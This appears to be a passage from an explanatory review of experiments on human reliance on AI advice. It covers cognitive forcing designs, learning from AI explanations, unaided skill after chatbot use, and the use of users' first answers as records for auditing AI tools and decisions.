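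The average ratings of the designs differed less than that correlation might suggest. On a five-point scale, participants rated their preference for the forcing designs at 3.62 and for the designs with immediate suggestions at 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. They found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but no more difficult to work with (2.84 against 2.86). They found working without any AI more difficult than using either type of design.

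### Who gains from being made to think

Psychologists call how much a person enjoys puzzling things out their *need for cognition*, and measure it with a questionnaire. Buçinca and colleagues used a four-question version, split participants at the middle score, and compared the effect of forcing in each half. The figures below pool the three forcing designs and cover only the meals where the AI was wrong.

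| | High need for cognition: suggestion at once | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: suggestion at once | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Also picked the best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more than those with a low need, and they worry that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence that it helped one group more is fairly weak. Forcing improved the choice of ingredient by similar amounts, 21 points in one group and 17 in the other. The conclusion rests mainly on the second row, where the gain was statistically significant for the high group (9 points) and not for the low group (3 points). But a significant result in one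 group and a non-significant one in the other don't show that the two gains differ. Each percentage in that row has a standard error of about 2 points, so the standard error of the 6-point difference between the gains is about 4 points, and the difference could be due to chance.

More surprisingly, the last row shows that people who enjoy thinking followed the AI's wrong choice more often than the others did, with or without forcing. The others made more mistakes of their own, such as picking a third ingredient. So the people who enjoy thinking may have gained more from forcing partly because they had been following the AI more.

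People with a high need for cognition were also the ones who disliked forcing. Their trust in the AI fell from 3.89 with immediate suggestions to 3.56 with forcing, and their preference for the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Ratings from people with a low need for cognition hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest giving this second group stricter forcing, since they seem to tolerate it.

Later studies offer only partial support. Swaroop and colleagues tried to predict who would overrely on the AI from need for cognition and the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness, but found only marginal correlations. How often people overrelied in the first half of the session was a better predictor of overreliance in the second half, so a tool could make better predictions by tracking its users' behavior than by giving them a questionnaire. Another experiment, described below, found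 that people with a high need for cognition learned more from AI explanations, but in a design where they did not answer first. Neither study repeated the 2021 comparison.

### Learning from the AI

Experienced professionals may need to answer before seeing AI advice to stay in practice, and newcomers may need to do so to learn the job. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested whether people learn from an AI while using it to make decisions. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each of eight nutrition facts, such as avocados being high in fat, came up in three questions. The first measured what people already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested them again without help.

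The researchers measured progress as a share of the possible improvement:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{later score}-\text{first score}}{1-\text{first score}}$$

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% has a gain of 0.5. A drop in score is instead divided by the first score. Each experiment compared one form of AI help with two conditions without AI. In one, people learned only whether their answer was right, and in the other they also got a short explanation.

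| AI help | Gain while the AI helped | Gain afterwards, without help | Afterwards: no AI, told right or wrong | Afterwards: no AI, told right or wrong and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation at once (251 people) | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Decide first, then recommendation and explanation (268) | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only (221) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

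All three forms of AI help improved decisions while people had them. But people who decided first learned no more than people told only whether they were right, which the researchers hadn't expected. People who got an explanation without a recommendation did learn. For example, they were told that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates and had to work out for themselves which meal that favoured. A repeat of that experiment with new participants gave the same result.

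After giving a first answer, people saw the same explanations whether these came from the AI or as feedback, but they learned only from the feedback. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may take expert feedback more seriously than an AI's opinion, or may accept or reject the AI's answer without combining it with what they know. Participants had also been told that the AI was usually but not always right, so they couldn't be sure that its explanation corrected a mistake.

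A maths study points the same way. According to the review *LLMs4All* (2025), students who tried practice problems before reading a language model's explanation scored 65–70% on a later test, against 50–60% for those who saw the correct answer before trying. Without an explanation, trying first made almost no difference (52–55% against 50–52%). The students who read explanations also saw the correct answer, so answering first may help people learn only when they find out afterwards whether they were right, and why. A hospital could arrange this by sending radiologists the biopsy results for cases they had read, alongside their first answers.

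The nutrition experiments are limited evidence about professional skills because their participants weren't experts, the AI was never wrong, and the final test came within minutes. Green and Chen's results are a little more hopeful, since the group that decided first seemed to learn from the model, though perhaps only the usual range of risks.

### Working alone before using a chatbot

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested whether the timing of AI access matters on a longer task. They asked 393 people to imagine being on a city council deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. Participants read seven documents of varying quality and wrote an essay defending their decision. Half had 10 minutes and half had 30. Some could question a chatbot built on GPT-4o about the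 documents for the first third of that time, some for the last third, some throughout and some not at all.

The essay score counted valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments about their reliability, with deductions for errors. The recall score was the number of documents whose main ideas people could summarise afterwards.

| Chatbot available | Essay, 10 minutes | Essay, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
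|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, the pattern reversed. The effect of timing clearly depended on how long people had (p < 0.001), although no difference between individual groups in the 30-minute essays was statistically significant. The evidence that starting alone protects memory is weaker, and suggestive at best, because the only significant gap in recall was between having the chatbot throughout and never having it.

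Among people with 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end also wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, with about as many arguments. Of the 48 who got it at the end, 15 made their essay more balanced while they had it. Eight of the 15 had started with only arguments against the offer, and added about two in favour that had also appeared in the chatbot's replies. A decide-first workflow is meant to encourage such revisions, although about a third of the 48 mentioned using the chatbot for reassurance.

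The study measured people's memory of documents they had just read, not their skill. It also didn't require them to commit to a decision before the chatbot became available, although many had presumably made up their minds by then.

### AI use in general

Other recent experiments compare people who used AI with people who didn't. They show what might happen to people's unaided ability when they use AI without safeguards, but they don't test whether answering before seeing the AI's advice would help.

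The strongest study is *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), in which 354 people solved fraction problems. Participants randomly assigned to the AI group could get a solution just by typing "answer?". After the researchers removed the assistant without warning, these participants did worse on three further problems and were less persistent than people who had worked alone throughout.

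In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help raised people's average score in a board game from 21.5 discs out of 64 to 27.3. In later rounds without help, they had no reliable advantage over people who never had AI help, and those who had done best with the AI tended to do worse alone.

Two studies grouped people by how they had used AI, which makes it harder to tell whether that use caused the differences in their results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Those who asked may have been weaker to begin with. In *Beyond Access* (2026), statistics students who used a language model in a guided way scored about 16 points higher on one quiz taken without help than those who used it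 without restrictions, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.079).

A decide-first workflow would at least give people practice. A radiologist who reads every image before seeing the AI's figures does as many unaided readings as before, while one who sees the figures first does none. But no experiment described here followed professionals for months or years, so these experiments don't show whether such practice prevents a loss of skill, or how much of it people would need. If a few unaided readings a week were enough, a clinic could hide the AI's answer on a random sample of cases and save time by showing it immediately on the rest.

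### Two objections to forcing people to think

Even if answering first helps, the finding may seem too obvious to be interesting. In a post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman (2022) describes feeling disappointed by studies of cognitive forcing functions, including those on AI advice and on sharing false news. If people decide better once something interrupts them, they weren't thinking much in the first place, and the problem starts to look trivial. She adds that "stop and think" is little help in harder cases, where people think carefully but start from mistaken beliefs. For example, a doctor who is sure that every enlarged heart means heart failure will record that diagnosis even after being made to wait.

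Hullman answers her own objection by arguing that a simple solution can still matter, and that if interrupting people works, there are probably other easy improvements to find. She suggests using the interruption as a baseline. If a new kind of explanation reduces overreliance no more than a pause does, the reduction should be attributed to the pause. The meal experiment supports this, because people who waited 30 seconds did about as well as people who answered first. Someone who replied to her post said that interrupting yourself is harder than it sounds, and recalled driving 45 minutes to work without paying attention to any of it.

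The results were also less predictable than the objection implies. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing did not improve overall accuracy, although they had expected it to. Gajos and Mamykina expected people who decided first to learn, but found no such learning.

Another objection, which Hullman doesn't raise, is that requiring people to answer first is paternalistic. An experienced radiologist who wants to see the AI's figures straight away could reasonably resent software that controls how they reach a judgment.

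But paternalism means restricting people for their own good, and the rule mostly protects someone else. Patients have an interest in their radiologist looking carefully, and nobody calls it paternalistic when breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. The objection is stronger when users bear the consequences themselves, as when they choose their own meals or investments, and stronger still if the rule doesn't work. An employer who makes professionals spend extra time needs evidence of a benefit, but the experiments with doctors and radiologists found no gain in overall accuracy.

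Letting users choose the design would respect their wishes, but the meal experiment suggests that they would often choose the one that protects them least. As a compromise, Buçinca and colleagues propose that software interrupt users less often, imposing the most effective forcing steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the final decision.

### The first answer as a record

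Researchers need people's first answers to see how those answers changed after AI advice. Fogliato and colleagues could count the radiologists' revisions only because their software kept both the first and final versions. Everett and colleagues could see that some scores fell after doctors read the AI's response, even though the average rose. Their transcripts also showed which doctors had skipped steps.

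A hospital could use the same records to check its AI tool before anyone knows the correct diagnoses. In the running example, where the user is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, they disagree on 38 cases in 100. Suppose that a software update or a new scanner cuts the AI's accuracy to 60%. Disagreements then rise to 46 in 100:

$$0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.6=0.46$$

Over 1,000 cases, that is about 80 more disagreements than usual, which would be hard to miss. In an AI-first workflow, users who follow the tool would repeat its new mistakes, so their final answers would agree with it more than they should. The check fails if busy users enter placeholder answers, because those also increase disagreements.

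The same record can expose the person who made the decision. Take the user from the running example who switches on 60% of disagreements when the AI is right and 30% when it is wrong. For every 100 cases, their file would contain these disagreements:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User kept their own answer | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| User switched to the AI's answer | 14.4 | 4.2 |

In about ten cases, the user overrode correct advice. An AI-first record would also show this, because the final answer differs from the AI's. In about four cases, the user had the right answer and gave it up, which only a decide-first record shows. If a radiologist marked fluid around a dog's lung, saw the tool's 20% estimate and changed the answer to "absent", the decide-first record would prove that they had noticed the fluid.

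Overall, this user is slightly more accurate than the AI. But a complaint or lawsuit would start from a case in which the user either abandoned a right answer to follow the AI or ignored its good advice, and either mistake looks damning by itself. The user cannot eliminate both kinds of mistake. Always following the AI would mean abandoning a right answer in 14 of every 100 cases, and never following it would mean ignoring good advice in 24.

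People who fear such a file may change their behaviour. If they expect more blame for ignoring the AI than for trusting it, they will accept advice they believe is wrong. They could also keep their first answers vague to hide later changes. Either reaction would make the record unreliable and weaken the judgment it was supposed to protect.

Some safeguards could make this worse. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists who see the AI's output first could write down their reasons when they disagree with a confident AI on a critical finding, as judges do when they depart from sentencing guidelines. They could instead get a second radiologist's opinion. Written reasons would help explain a reasonable decision that turned out badly. But if only disagreement requires them, agreeing with the AI becomes the easier choice on a busy day. In a decide-first workflow, the software could ask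 for a sentence whenever the user's final answer differs from their first answer or the AI's, so that switching and holding firm take the same effort.

Hospitals could also separate the record's two uses, checking the tool and investigating individual cases. Checking the tool requires only totals across many users, so the people doing it don't need to see names. Individual files could stay closed unless a case needs investigating, and then the investigators should see how that user's other disagreements with the tool turned out. Storing a confidence rating with the first answer would also help, by showing which answers the user was unsure of.
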